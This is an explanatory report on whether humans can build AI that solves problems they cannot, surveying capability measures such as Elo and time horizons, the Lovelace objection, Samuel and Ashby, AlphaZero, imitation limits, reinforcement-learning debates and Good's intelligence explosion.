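# Can humans design an AI that knows answers they cannot find, and how large a capability gap would that take?

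## What the question asks

Researchers and philosophers have argued since the first electronic computers over whether people can build a machine that solves problems its makers cannot. Nobody disputes that machines can outdo their makers on some problems, as a pocket calculator does when it multiplies faster and more accurately than the engineers who designed it. The argument is about problems for which the makers have no method to give the machine, such as an open question in mathematics or the cause of a disease. It has intensified since language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, began to produce proofs for open mathematical problems.

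People must design the AI, choose what it learns from and decide whether it works, all without having the answer they want from it. It is not obvious where that answer would come from or how they would recognise it.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, that people grow more capable as their tools improve, so what humans can do keeps changing. If those tools include AI, humans could do anything a superhuman machine can do by building the machine and asking it, and the answer to this report's question would be "no" by definition. The study therefore limits the humans to the technology of 2010. To count as superintelligent, a system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with that technology, and it must do so perhaps ten times faster. This standard is very high, and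 a lower one would do for many purposes, but under any standard the people in the comparison have to work without the machine. The capability gap is the difference in problem-solving ability between the two sides, and it means little unless its measure is stated, whether time, number of attempts, rating or length of task.

### Five meanings of "cannot"

"Humans cannot know the answer" may mean only that no one has found it yet. This is often true of security flaws in public software. Among the AI achievements that Genewein and colleagues list is a run that found nearly a thousand flaws in the core of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. Each flaw could give an ordinary user administrator powers. Anyone may read Linux's source code, so a patient programmer could have found any one of them.

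An answer may also take longer than a lifetime to reach. One example is the result of scrambling a number a trillion times, applying the same fixed rule to each new result, when the rule has no shortcut. A schoolchild could do any single round, but a person who did one round a second without sleeping would need about 31,700 years to finish.

People can sometimes check an answer that they have no practical way to find. For example, someone working with pencil and paper would never find the two factors of a 100-digit number made by multiplying two 50-digit primes. If they were given the factors, they could check them in an afternoon by long multiplication, which takes about 2,500 single-digit products plus the additions.

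In other cases people can confirm the answer only through another machine. In November 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of code, and Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that no human could reasonably check every step by hand.

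"Cannot" may also mean that no human could understand the answer, however long they tried. Nobody has a confirmed example. The usual illustration is an animal, such as a dog, which could never learn why there is no largest prime, however long it was taught. People easily confuse this condition with a much weaker one, that nobody has understood the answer so far. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the Riemann proof. His remark leaves open whether any human could.

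The meanings overlap, since factoring the 100-digit number by hand would also take more than a lifetime. But its factors are easy to check, while a person who doubts the result of the trillion rounds of scrambling has little choice but to repeat them.

### Knowing, and checking

Here, a system knows the answer to a question if it reliably produces the right one. This is a weaker sense of "know" than in most philosophy, because it doesn't require the system to be conscious or to believe its output. By this standard, a calculator knows the square root of 7 to eight decimal places.

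The word "reliably" rules out luck. A program that guesses right once in a hundred tries does not know the answer, because nobody can tell the right guess from the other ninety-nine. The program does know the answer when combined with a checker, which is any procedure, human or mechanical, that can tell a right answer from a wrong one without having to find the answer itself. For example, long multiplication can check whether proposed factors of a number are correct.

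The strictest checkers in mathematics are programs. A formal proof spells out an argument so completely that a program can test every logical step. Mathematicians wrote the machine-checked proofs of 2026 in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Lean can confirm that an argument proves the claim at the top of the file, but not that the claim matches the famous problem it is meant to express. Someone still has to read the statement and check for extra assumptions.

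### Faster, more numerous, or better

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a machine might surpass people. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together, and its owners can improve it by adding members or organising them better. Leo and Pablo, in *Collective superintelligence*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's online reference work, require its performance to vastly outstrip that of any present thinking system across many very general domains, which excludes ordinary companies and universities. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. It need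 not be better or faster at tasks humans already manage, though Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, require it to be at least as fast as a typical human mind. Bostrom thought that each form could in time bring about the others, so all three could eventually reach the same things even though they differ in what they can do directly.

More workers can substitute for a faster one only when the work is parallel, meaning that it splits into parts that many workers can do at once. Work is serial when each step needs the result of the one before. The trillion rounds of scrambling are serial, so a second worker would not help. Trying every key on a large ring is parallel. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, makes the same distinction when it defines a long task in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems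 as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them out. Repairing a complex program cannot be shared out in that way, because each fix reveals new faults that only make sense to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

Serial speed is how fast one chain of reasoning runs when each step depends on the one before it. Parallel copies are many instances of the same system working on one problem at the same time. The guide to Bostrom's chapter compares the two using the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people at normal speed find it only a bit sooner. The guide concludes that a fast mind can do whatever a comparable group can, at least as well. The one apparent exception is that groups combine different knowledge and approaches, but a single fast system could try the different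 approaches in turn.

### How a language model produces an answer

Most of the recent evidence concerns language models, and how people make them matters to this question. A language model is a neural network, a very large number of simple calculating units arranged in connected layers. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and programmers do not set the weights by hand.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of training that set the weights. In pre-training, developers run a huge amount of text through the network. The network predicts how each passage continues, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The network learns patterns that help it predict,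 including grammar, facts and methods of calculation.

In post-training, developers may then train the model further on examples from one field. They also use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. The reward can come from human feedback, which moves the model towards outputs people prefer. For tasks with a factual answer, such as mathematics and programming, the reward can come from an automatic test of whether the output is correct, so nobody needs to have written out the solution beforehand.

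A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of roughly three-quarters of an English word by OpenAI's estimate. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* shows how one encoding splits "tiktoken is great!" into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". To answer a question, the model calculates which tokens are likely to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Writing these steps, which the user may never see, has brought large gains in mathematics and programming.

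Writing a chain of thought is serial work, because each token depends on the ones before it. But a company can run many copies of the same model. Genewein and colleagues stress that the copies can be exact down to the memory state, so a thousand instances, unlike the members of a human team, may all start with everything one instance has learned.

### Two measures of the gap

Where a machine and a person can play against each other, the usual measure is the Elo rating, a scale of playing strength that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. The difference between two ratings gives the expected score, with a win worth 1 and a draw ½. The Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae* puts it as

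expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)),

where D is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A player 200 points stronger than the opponent has D = −200 and expects about 0.76 points a game; at 400 points the figure is about 0.91, and at 800 about 0.99. The official table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), differs slightly (0.92 at 400 points) and rounds to a perfect score above 735. The regulations add that the rating difference behind a perfect score is "necessarily indeterminate". This matters for very strong machines. One that wins every game has shown that the gap is large, and the games cannot show how large.

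Most problems have no opponent, and for these METR uses the time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed experts on a range of tasks, ran AI systems on the same tasks, and fitted a curve of the chance of success against the time the humans had needed. The time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. For o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, it was around 110 minutes.

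The figure measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI runs, since AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Like Elo, the measure also stops being useful at the top of its range. Since May 2026, METR has warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks.

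### One task or every task

A machine that can do only one thing may still score high on either measure. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a table by Morris and colleagues that rates systems separately on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they handle. The table puts the chess program Stockfish and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at the top level of performance, above every human, but in the "narrow" column. It also lists calculator software as narrow, but does not count it as AI. At the time, it marked general AI that outperforms every human as "not yet achieved".

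Genewein and colleagues likewise do not count AlphaFold or the Go program AlphaGo as superintelligent, because they require a superintelligence to outperform humans across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. As a theoretical basis, they cite a score that averages a system's performance over all computable tasks, giving more weight to simpler ones. They add that even a system that scored far above humans would not be omniscient or omnipotent, because physics and the theory of computation limit any machine.

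Present language models fall between the calculator and that ideal. Their abilities are uneven, so a single figure for the capability gap would hide large differences between tasks. METR (2026) reports that time horizons are fairly similar in mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen.

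People who accept these definitions still disagree about what machines can do, and they hold four main positions. The first is that a machine cannot exceed its designers or its training data, because everything it produces must first have been put in as instructions or examples. The second is that speed and copies are enough for machines to surpass us. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for this in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that transistors switch billions of times a second while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times, and that a digital mind can duplicate itself. The third, a reply to the second, is that speed and copies help less than they seem to, because many problems cannot be divided among workers and others depend on events in the world that thinking cannot speed up. The fourth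 is that certain answers may lie beyond any human mind, so that no explanation would let a person understand them.

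## The view that a machine cannot exceed its designers or its training data

The idea that a machine can only give back what people put into it is older than the computer. In the 1830s Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical calculator that would have taken its instructions from punched cards. Ada Lovelace warned readers in her 1843 notes on the design that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform", she wrote.

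Lovelace's argument is serious when applied to open problems. To order a machine to do something, a person needs a method. Nobody had a method for proving the Riemann hypothesis, so on her account nobody could have ordered a machine to prove it. The engine could save mathematicians a great deal of labour, but only on problems they already knew how to solve.

Theologians had long relied on a similar idea in the argument from design, which holds that living things are too well made to have arisen without a maker. The argument assumes that a thing cannot show more design than its maker put in. If that is true of eyes and wings, it should also be true of chess programs. Roger Conant connects the argument to computers in his introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of the 1981 collection of papers by the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby.

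François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued for this view empirically in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. In a passage that Mind Matters (2018) quotes, he writes that of the billions of human brains that have existed, none has designed an intelligence greater than itself on its own. He reasons that if one person could do it in a lifetime, somebody would have done it by now.

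Chollet's argument has an advantage over Lovelace's because it does not depend on how any particular machine works. But the billions of people he counts are weak evidence, since almost none of them had a computer and very few tried. In 1940, the same reasoning would have led to the false conclusion that no human can design a machine that beats its designer at draughts. The words "on its own" also limit the claim, because nobody builds a modern AI alone. Chollet's essay goes on to allow that civilisation as a whole may one day produce artificial minds more capable than any single person. Even if his claim is true, a large company could still build a machine that finds answers none of its staff can find.

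### Turing, Samuel and Wiener

Alan Turing answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He first repeated the physicist Douglas Hartree's point from a year earlier that her words described the engine she knew and did not rule out a machine that learns. Turing added that the Analytical Engine was a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital computer, including one that learns.

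Turing then took up a different form of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He thought the objection rested on the assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences, a mistake to which he considered philosophers and mathematicians especially prone. A person can learn the rules of chess in an evening, and those rules determine the best move in every position, but nobody knows what most of those moves are. Lovelace's conclusion requires that we know what a machine will produce, which does not follow from our having given it its rules.

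Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) suggested that a chess machine might well defeat the person who programmed it. The designer could easily weaken the machine's play, as the article added, but that doesn't show that the designer could beat it at full strength.

Within a decade, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had built a working example, a program that played draughts (checkers). He reported in 1959 that it could learn, in eight or ten hours of machine time, to play a better game than he could. The program could not work through every possible game. Samuel estimated that doing so would involve about 10^40 choices of move and take 10^21 centuries at three choices every billionth of a second.

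The program instead looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it reached using a weighted sum of features, such as the number of pieces on each side. It then worked backwards from these scores to the best available move, on the assumption that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the machine. Samuel gave it a list of features that he thought might matter, but did not tell it how much weight most of them deserved, or even whether they were good or bad.

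The program found the weights by comparing two scores for the same position, one from the features alone and one from looking several moves ahead. The second was usually more accurate, so when they differed, the program adjusted the weights to bring the first closer to it. It also stored positions it had met, with their scores. If a three-move search ended on a stored position whose score already came from a three-move search, the program was in effect looking six moves ahead.

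In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". His example was a draughts program that learned and could defeat its programmer. He thought people should entirely reject what he called the attitude of the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine which nobody has put into it. He granted that people might in principle eventually understand any part of a machine's behaviour, but they might do so long after the machine had finished, when they could no longer change the result.

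Samuel disagreed, although he had written the program himself, in a reply published in *Science* in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces parts of it. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. Any intentions a machine seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

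Samuel could take Lovelace's side despite having lost to his own program because he was denying that machines have wills, whereas Wiener's claim was about what they can do. The two men agreed on performance, since Samuel had reported the result himself. His rule that nothing comes out that has not been put in is correct if "put in" covers every consequence of the programmer's instructions, including those the programmer could never have worked out. In that sense, the rule does not limit what a machine can find.

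The draughts program was still modest evidence, because the author it beat was not a champion. In 1962 it won a widely reported game against Robert Nealey, but the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* notes that people came to exaggerate this achievement and wrongly concluded that draughts was solved.

### Ashby's selection amplifier

Samuel and Wiener had an example of a machine that outplayed its maker, and Ashby had already offered a general account of how this is possible. His 1956 essay *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, reprinted in the same collection, starts from the claim that solving a problem means selecting the right answer from a set of candidates. To show that candidates are easy to generate, he takes a short trigonometric equation of 13 symbols, each drawn from a set of 50. There are 50^13 such strings, or about 2^73, so about 73 binary digits are enough to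 specify any one of them. He calculates that if each molecule's turns to left and right after a collision count as binary digits, the air in a cubic centimetre produces the equation more than 100,000 times a second. It also produces every false equation of the same length, so the mathematician's skill lies in telling which ones to keep.

Ashby then considers a critic who says that a selecting device can do no more than its designer, because it can select only what the designer made it to select. He answers with an analogy. A medieval engineer who understood levers and pulleys would have said that no machine can deliver more work than a man puts in, yet a single stoker shovelling coal can keep all the wheels of a factory turning. This does not break the law of conservation of energy, because the process has two stages. The stoker uses a little energy to lift coal into the furnace, and the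 coal then releases far more energy, which turns the wheels. His effort controls that larger supply.

Selection can work in the same way. A gardener who chooses a sieve has chosen something that will pick out the stones for him. Ashby quantifies the amplification with the example of a telephone call. He wants a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. In information theory, choosing one item out of N takes log2 N bits, so choosing Green takes one bit. His secretary then has to find Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which takes about 15.6 bits. Ashby's one-bit choice has led to a 15.6-bit selection.

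The extra 14.6 bits in the example came from the directory, where the secretary found Green's number, just as the stoker got his energy from the coal. A selection amplifier needs a supply of information, but its designer does not have to know that information himself.

Ashby's earlier paper, *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* (1952), argues, in Conant's summary, that a machine can come to show more design than its designer put in if the designer builds it to use information from its own experience. The machine's real designers are then the engineer and the environment together. The view that a machine cannot exceed its designer would have a better case if the machine were a sealed device that only replays stored instructions, because such a device can produce only those instructions and whatever follows from them.

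Ashby had built a machine on this principle, the Homeostat. It consisted of four boxes of electrical components that acted on one another, with four needles to show its state. It could come to rest only when all four needles were stable at the centre. Until then, it kept changing its own settings according to a table of random numbers. Ashby had set this goal, but he did not know in advance which of the about 300,000 possible combinations of settings would steady the needles after a given disturbance. The machine found one by trial and error.

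Trial and error can be hopelessly slow, as Ashby recognised. If an answer has 1,000 parts, each with 100 possible values, there are 100^1000 combinations, and testing them all at one a second would take more than 10^1992 years. A machine that tested a million combinations every microsecond would reduce the exponent by only 12. But if the searcher can test each part separately, it needs only 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 tests, which would take a little over a day at one a second. In the best case, where every test rules out half of the remaining combinations, about 6,600 tests are enough. A selection amplifier therefore depends heavily on feedback about partial success, and Ashby could only argue that many practical problems would provide it.

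### AlphaZero

The clearest evidence against this view comes from board games. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played far better than the people who programmed it. But they had built a lot of human chess knowledge into it, so a critic could say that it was just applying human ideas faster. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had also learned from human games before it played against itself.

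David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaZero in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018). They gave it the rules of each game but no information about how to play well. It started with random weights, so its first moves were random.

AlphaZero has a neural network that takes a position and produces two things: a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the final result. During training, the program played both sides of every game. Before each move it ran 800 simulated continuations, using the network's estimates to decide which lines deserved more attention. This search usually gave a better set of move probabilities than the network's first guess. After the game, the program knew who had won. Training then changed the weights to reduce the quantity

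(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a small term that stops the weights from growing too large. Here z is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), v is the result that the network had predicted, p(a) is the probability the network gave to move a, and π(a) is the probability that the search gave to it. The first part makes the network a better judge of positions. The second makes its first guess more like the result of a search. A better first guess leads to a better search in the next game, which gives the network a better example to learn from.

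AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, on thousands of specialised chips. After four hours it was ahead of Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs and already far above any human player. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won the match even though it examined only about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

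Nobody at DeepMind could have told AlphaZero how to play like that. Ashby's condition explains where the skill came from, because each finished game gave the program information that its designers did not have. AlphaZero could get this information without observing the outside world, since the rules of chess already determine the result of every line of play, and the program learned by working some of those lines out. Mathematics is similar in this respect, but in medicine no amount of self-play will reveal how a drug affects the liver unless somebody has measured it.

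AlphaZero is a counterexample to the general principle behind Lovelace's remark and the argument from design, because that principle would apply even to a single game. It does not refute Chollet's argument, which was about general intelligence.

### What the designer must still supply

The objection is partly right. DeepMind's researchers did not need to know good moves, but they did have to tell the program what counts as winning. Samuel had noticed the same thing. His program counted having more pieces than its opponent as an advantage. If he reversed the sign of that term, the program would play give-away draughts, in which the aim is to lose all one's pieces, and practice would only make it better at losing them. Samuel concluded that the experimenter has to fix this sign, since it is part of the instructions that define the machine's task.

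Ashby's designer likewise has to describe the answer he wants. In his economic example, he wants an organisation of society that stays stable with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a family income of at least £500 a year. The method is useful because a person can write that description without knowing how to achieve it. But the description may not match what the person wants. Wiener warned that people who use a fast machine had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. In one of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner by filling the warehouse with bottles that nobody will buy.

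The designer must supply a criterion of success, and for some problems this is easy. "Find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is this 100-digit number" is a complete criterion, and a proof checker provides one for any theorem that can be stated in its language. Lovelace's objection still has force for other questions, such as whether a new theory of consciousness is right, because nobody has a criterion that a machine could apply. A company can train a model on human ratings instead, but if the raters cannot tell a true theory from a persuasive false one, their ratings will not teach the model the difference.

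### The imitation ceiling

Language models revived the objection in another form because they learn from human writing in pre-training, whereas AlphaZero learned from the results of games. A critic can accept that machines can exceed their designers at board games and still argue that a model trained to imitate people will, at best, match them.

The mathematics of pre-training gives this view some support. At each position in the training text, the model assigns a probability p to the token that comes next, and training reduces the average of −log p. This average is lowest when the model's probabilities exactly match how often people would continue the text each way. A model that achieved this would write as people do and make their mistakes as often as they do.

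Suppose the training data comes from several experts, where expert i wrote a share w_i of it and scores r_i on some test. A perfect imitator that samples from the mixture will score Σ w_i r_i on average. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest value, so the imitator cannot beat the best expert. It will usually do worse, because it also imitates the others.

This limit applies to perfect imitation. Developers can exceed it by changing how the model uses the probabilities, choosing data that its authors could not have predicted, or training the model to do something other than imitate.

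### When errors cancel

A group of imperfect judges can do better than any of its members. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the conditions in 1785. Take 101 judges who must each answer yes or no, and suppose that each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right whenever at least 51 of them are, which has probability

Σ C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101−k), summed from k = 51 to 101.

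This comes to about 0.98. With 11 judges the figure is only about 0.75, so most of the gain comes from numbers.

The gain depends on the judges making independent errors. Suppose instead that all the judges have learned the same false answer to a quarter of the questions, and that on the rest each is independently right 80% of the time. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall (0.75 × 0.8), but the majority is now right only about 75% of the time, and adding more judges won't improve that. Similarly, polling more people before Copernicus would not have corrected the common belief that the Sun goes round the Earth.

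A language model can carry out this kind of vote without separate judges, because its probabilities already combine the habits of many authors. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks the likeliest option. At temperature T, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose three chess moves have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged, so the model imitates a randomly chosen player. A temperature of 0.1 raises the first to more than 99%, so the model almost always plays the most common move.

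*Transcendence* (2024), by Edwin Zhang and colleagues, tested whether a model can exceed its training data. They trained language models on human chess games from Lichess, leaving out every game by players above a chosen rating. Models limited to players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500 when the sampling temperature was close to zero. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1500 should average about 0.95 points per game against one rated 1000. At a temperature of 1, the models lost their advantage over the players they had trained on.

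The researchers also trained a model on players rated up to 1500, and it did not clearly surpass them. They attributed this to these players making less varied mistakes, which leaves fewer errors for the vote to cancel. This explanation fits Condorcet's condition. The experiment was small, and 1500 is an ordinary club rating that thousands of people exceed. It showed that a model can surpass the players it imitates, but it did not produce play that a strong human would find difficult.

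Voting has a more basic weakness on open problems. It picks the answer most people would give, and most people would give a wrong answer or none. If one author in a thousand had the right idea, a majority vote would discard it. Averaging helps with questions that many people can nearly answer.

### Predicting more than the authors knew

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the assumption that a model which predicts human writing needs only the abilities of the people who wrote it. In *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, another supplement to their book, they give the example of Tycho Brahe, who recorded the position of Mars night after night in the late 1500s. He never discovered the laws of its motion, which Johannes Kepler later derived from Brahe's data.

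Now imagine an AI trained only on text written up to 1601, which has to predict each entry in Brahe's journal before seeing it. Brahe only had to look up and write down what he saw. The AI cannot see the sky, so it must work out where Mars will be, including when the planet will appear to stop and move backwards. Training strengthens whatever parts of the network make these predictions more accurate. A network that had found the laws of planetary motion would predict the entries very well, even though Brahe never found those laws himself.

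Yudkowsky had given a purer example in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). The internet probably contains a list of large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The person who made the list started with the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first, so to predict the primes that follow it has to factor the product, which may be practically impossible.

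This answers the claim that human text contains only problems at a human level of difficulty. Much of it records things that people observed rather than worked out, such as weather readings, laboratory results and the outcomes of trials. But the example of the primes also shows that training may not produce an ability even if it would improve a model's predictions. A model could reduce its error slightly by learning to factor large numbers, and no language model has learned to do so.

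Keyon Vafa and colleagues came close to testing the Brahe case in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions well. To test whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, they trained it further to predict the force on each planet. The predicted forces implied a law that made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network seems to have learned shortcuts that worked for the orbits it had seen. Yudkowsky and Soares mention such findings in a note and grant that, when they drafted the piece in early 2025, language models did not yet look able to exceed their teachers. They maintain that no theoretical barrier prevents it, and they added later that models had begun to do new mathematics.

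Their argument that this is possible is sound, but it needs more support as a forecast, because it does not establish how much data or computation a network would need to find the law instead of the shortcut.

### Rewarding answers that pass a check

When the reward comes from an automatic test, reinforcement learning does not require examples to imitate. The designer supplies a criterion and the model generates candidate solutions, much as Ashby described. The model can therefore learn solutions that nobody has written before.

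In practice there may be another ceiling. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after this kind of training. The base model is the one that comes out of pre-training. They used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

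pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds on 1% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 0.01 and a pass@256 of about 0.92.

On a single attempt, the trained models did much better than their base models, as expected. When both had tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. Yue and colleagues found this in mathematics, programming and problems that involve images. With enough attempts, a base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could, and some others.

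This can happen, for example, if both models are given the same 100 problems and the base model can solve 80 of them, but only on 2% of its attempts, while the trained model can solve 60 of them on 90% of its attempts. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves one or two on average and the trained model solves 54. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves about 80 and the trained model solves 60. Training has made the model far more reliable on 60 problems but unable to solve the other 20. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as then practised, mostly made models more reliable at what the base model could already do. Training a model on a stronger model's written solutions did extend the range of problems it could solve.

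Several groups disputed this. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) objected that pass@k counts lucky guesses. One of the main tests, an American school competition called the AIME, has whole-number answers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right answer to a problem within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. When Wen and colleagues required the reasoning to be correct as well as the answer, the trained models kept their lead at large numbers of attempts. Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading the base models' reasoning on some of the hardest problems, and they found at least one sound solution for most of these. Guessing probably explains only part of their result.

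Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia suspected that the training had been too short. In *ProRL* (2025), they trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems from mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the base model could not solve no matter how many attempts it had, and it improved most where the base model had been weakest. In *The Invisible Leash* (2025), Fang Wu and colleagues examined models of this kind and also found that new solutions sometimes appear, but that training usually removed more correct solutions from the model's range than it added.

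Experiments with artificial tasks give a cleaner test, because researchers can be sure that the skill was not in the base model's training. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) invented operations on strings of letters, gave them meaningless names and taught them to a model one at a time. After reinforcement learning on problems that combined two operations, the model solved problems that combined more than two, which it had never practised. A model trained on worked examples of the same problems instead did much worse. In *DELTA-Code* (2025), Yiyou Sun and colleagues chose families of programming problems that the base model could not solve even in many attempts. They first gave partial credit for programs that passed some of the tests, and later rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed near zero for a long time, then rose abruptly, in some families to nearly 100%.

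The partial credit matters because the training method compares attempts at the same problem and favours the better ones. Without partial credit, attempts that all fail receive the same reward, and the model has nothing to learn from. This is again Ashby's problem of the thousand components, in which a search with no feedback until the very end may never finish. AlphaZero avoided it because it played both sides, so even two weak players regularly produced a winner to learn from. But a model might make a million attempts to prove an open conjecture without a single success.

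Experiments by Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue (2025) may reconcile the results. They trained small models from scratch on artificial reasoning problems, so they knew exactly what pre-training had covered. Reinforcement learning extended the range of problems a model could solve when the practice problems were just beyond what the model could do reliably. Practice on easy problems only sharpened existing skills, and practice on problems that were far too hard achieved little.

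If this is right, the base model limits where reinforcement learning can start more than where it ends. A model that masters slightly harder problems can build on them to solve harder ones still, provided that someone or something supplies problems of the right difficulty. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Thomas Hubert and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, did this for mathematics. When it could not solve a problem, it generated many variations, practised on those using Lean to check its proofs, and then returned to the original. It solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad this way, including the one that the fewest contestants solved. The people who set that problem already had a solution, so this was not yet a case of a machine exceeding its makers.

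Even if training only sharpens a model, making correct answers it could already produce more likely, the gain can be large. A base model that finds a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts is useful only with a checker, and it needs about 10,000 runs. A sharpened model that finds the proof nine times in ten needs only one or two.

The machine-checked proofs of 2026 count against the strict view that a model can only imitate its training data, since no human had written those proofs down for a model to copy. They do not settle the dispute over reinforcement learning. That would require measuring how often the base models would have produced the same proofs, given Lean to check their attempts and enough computing power to keep trying.

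## The argument that faster hardware and more copies make a superhuman solver

Suppose that learning from human work did hold a machine to the level of a capable researcher. The machine might still solve problems that its makers cannot, if it thought thousands of times faster than they do or if its owner could run a million copies of it. The argument for this has four premises:

1. People will build a machine that does intellectual work about as well as a capable human.
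2. Electronic hardware can do that work much faster than a brain can.
3. The computers that trained the machine can run a great many copies of it.
4. Enough capable minds, working fast enough, can solve problems that their makers could not solve in the time they have.

The conclusion is that people can build a machine that solves problems they cannot solve themselves. This depends heavily on premise 1, because speed only multiplies the ability a mind already has. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would ever reach a human insight. Premise 4 depends on how much of a problem can be split among many workers, a limit described by Amdahl's law. Premises 2 and 3 are about hardware, so they can be tested with arithmetic.

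### From Good to the "country of geniuses"

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic version of the wider argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design one better still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

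In a passage in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, Good expects computers to send pulses perhaps a million times faster than the brain. But he concludes that an ultraintelligent machine will probably still need to be "ultraparallel", with a very large number of parts working at once.

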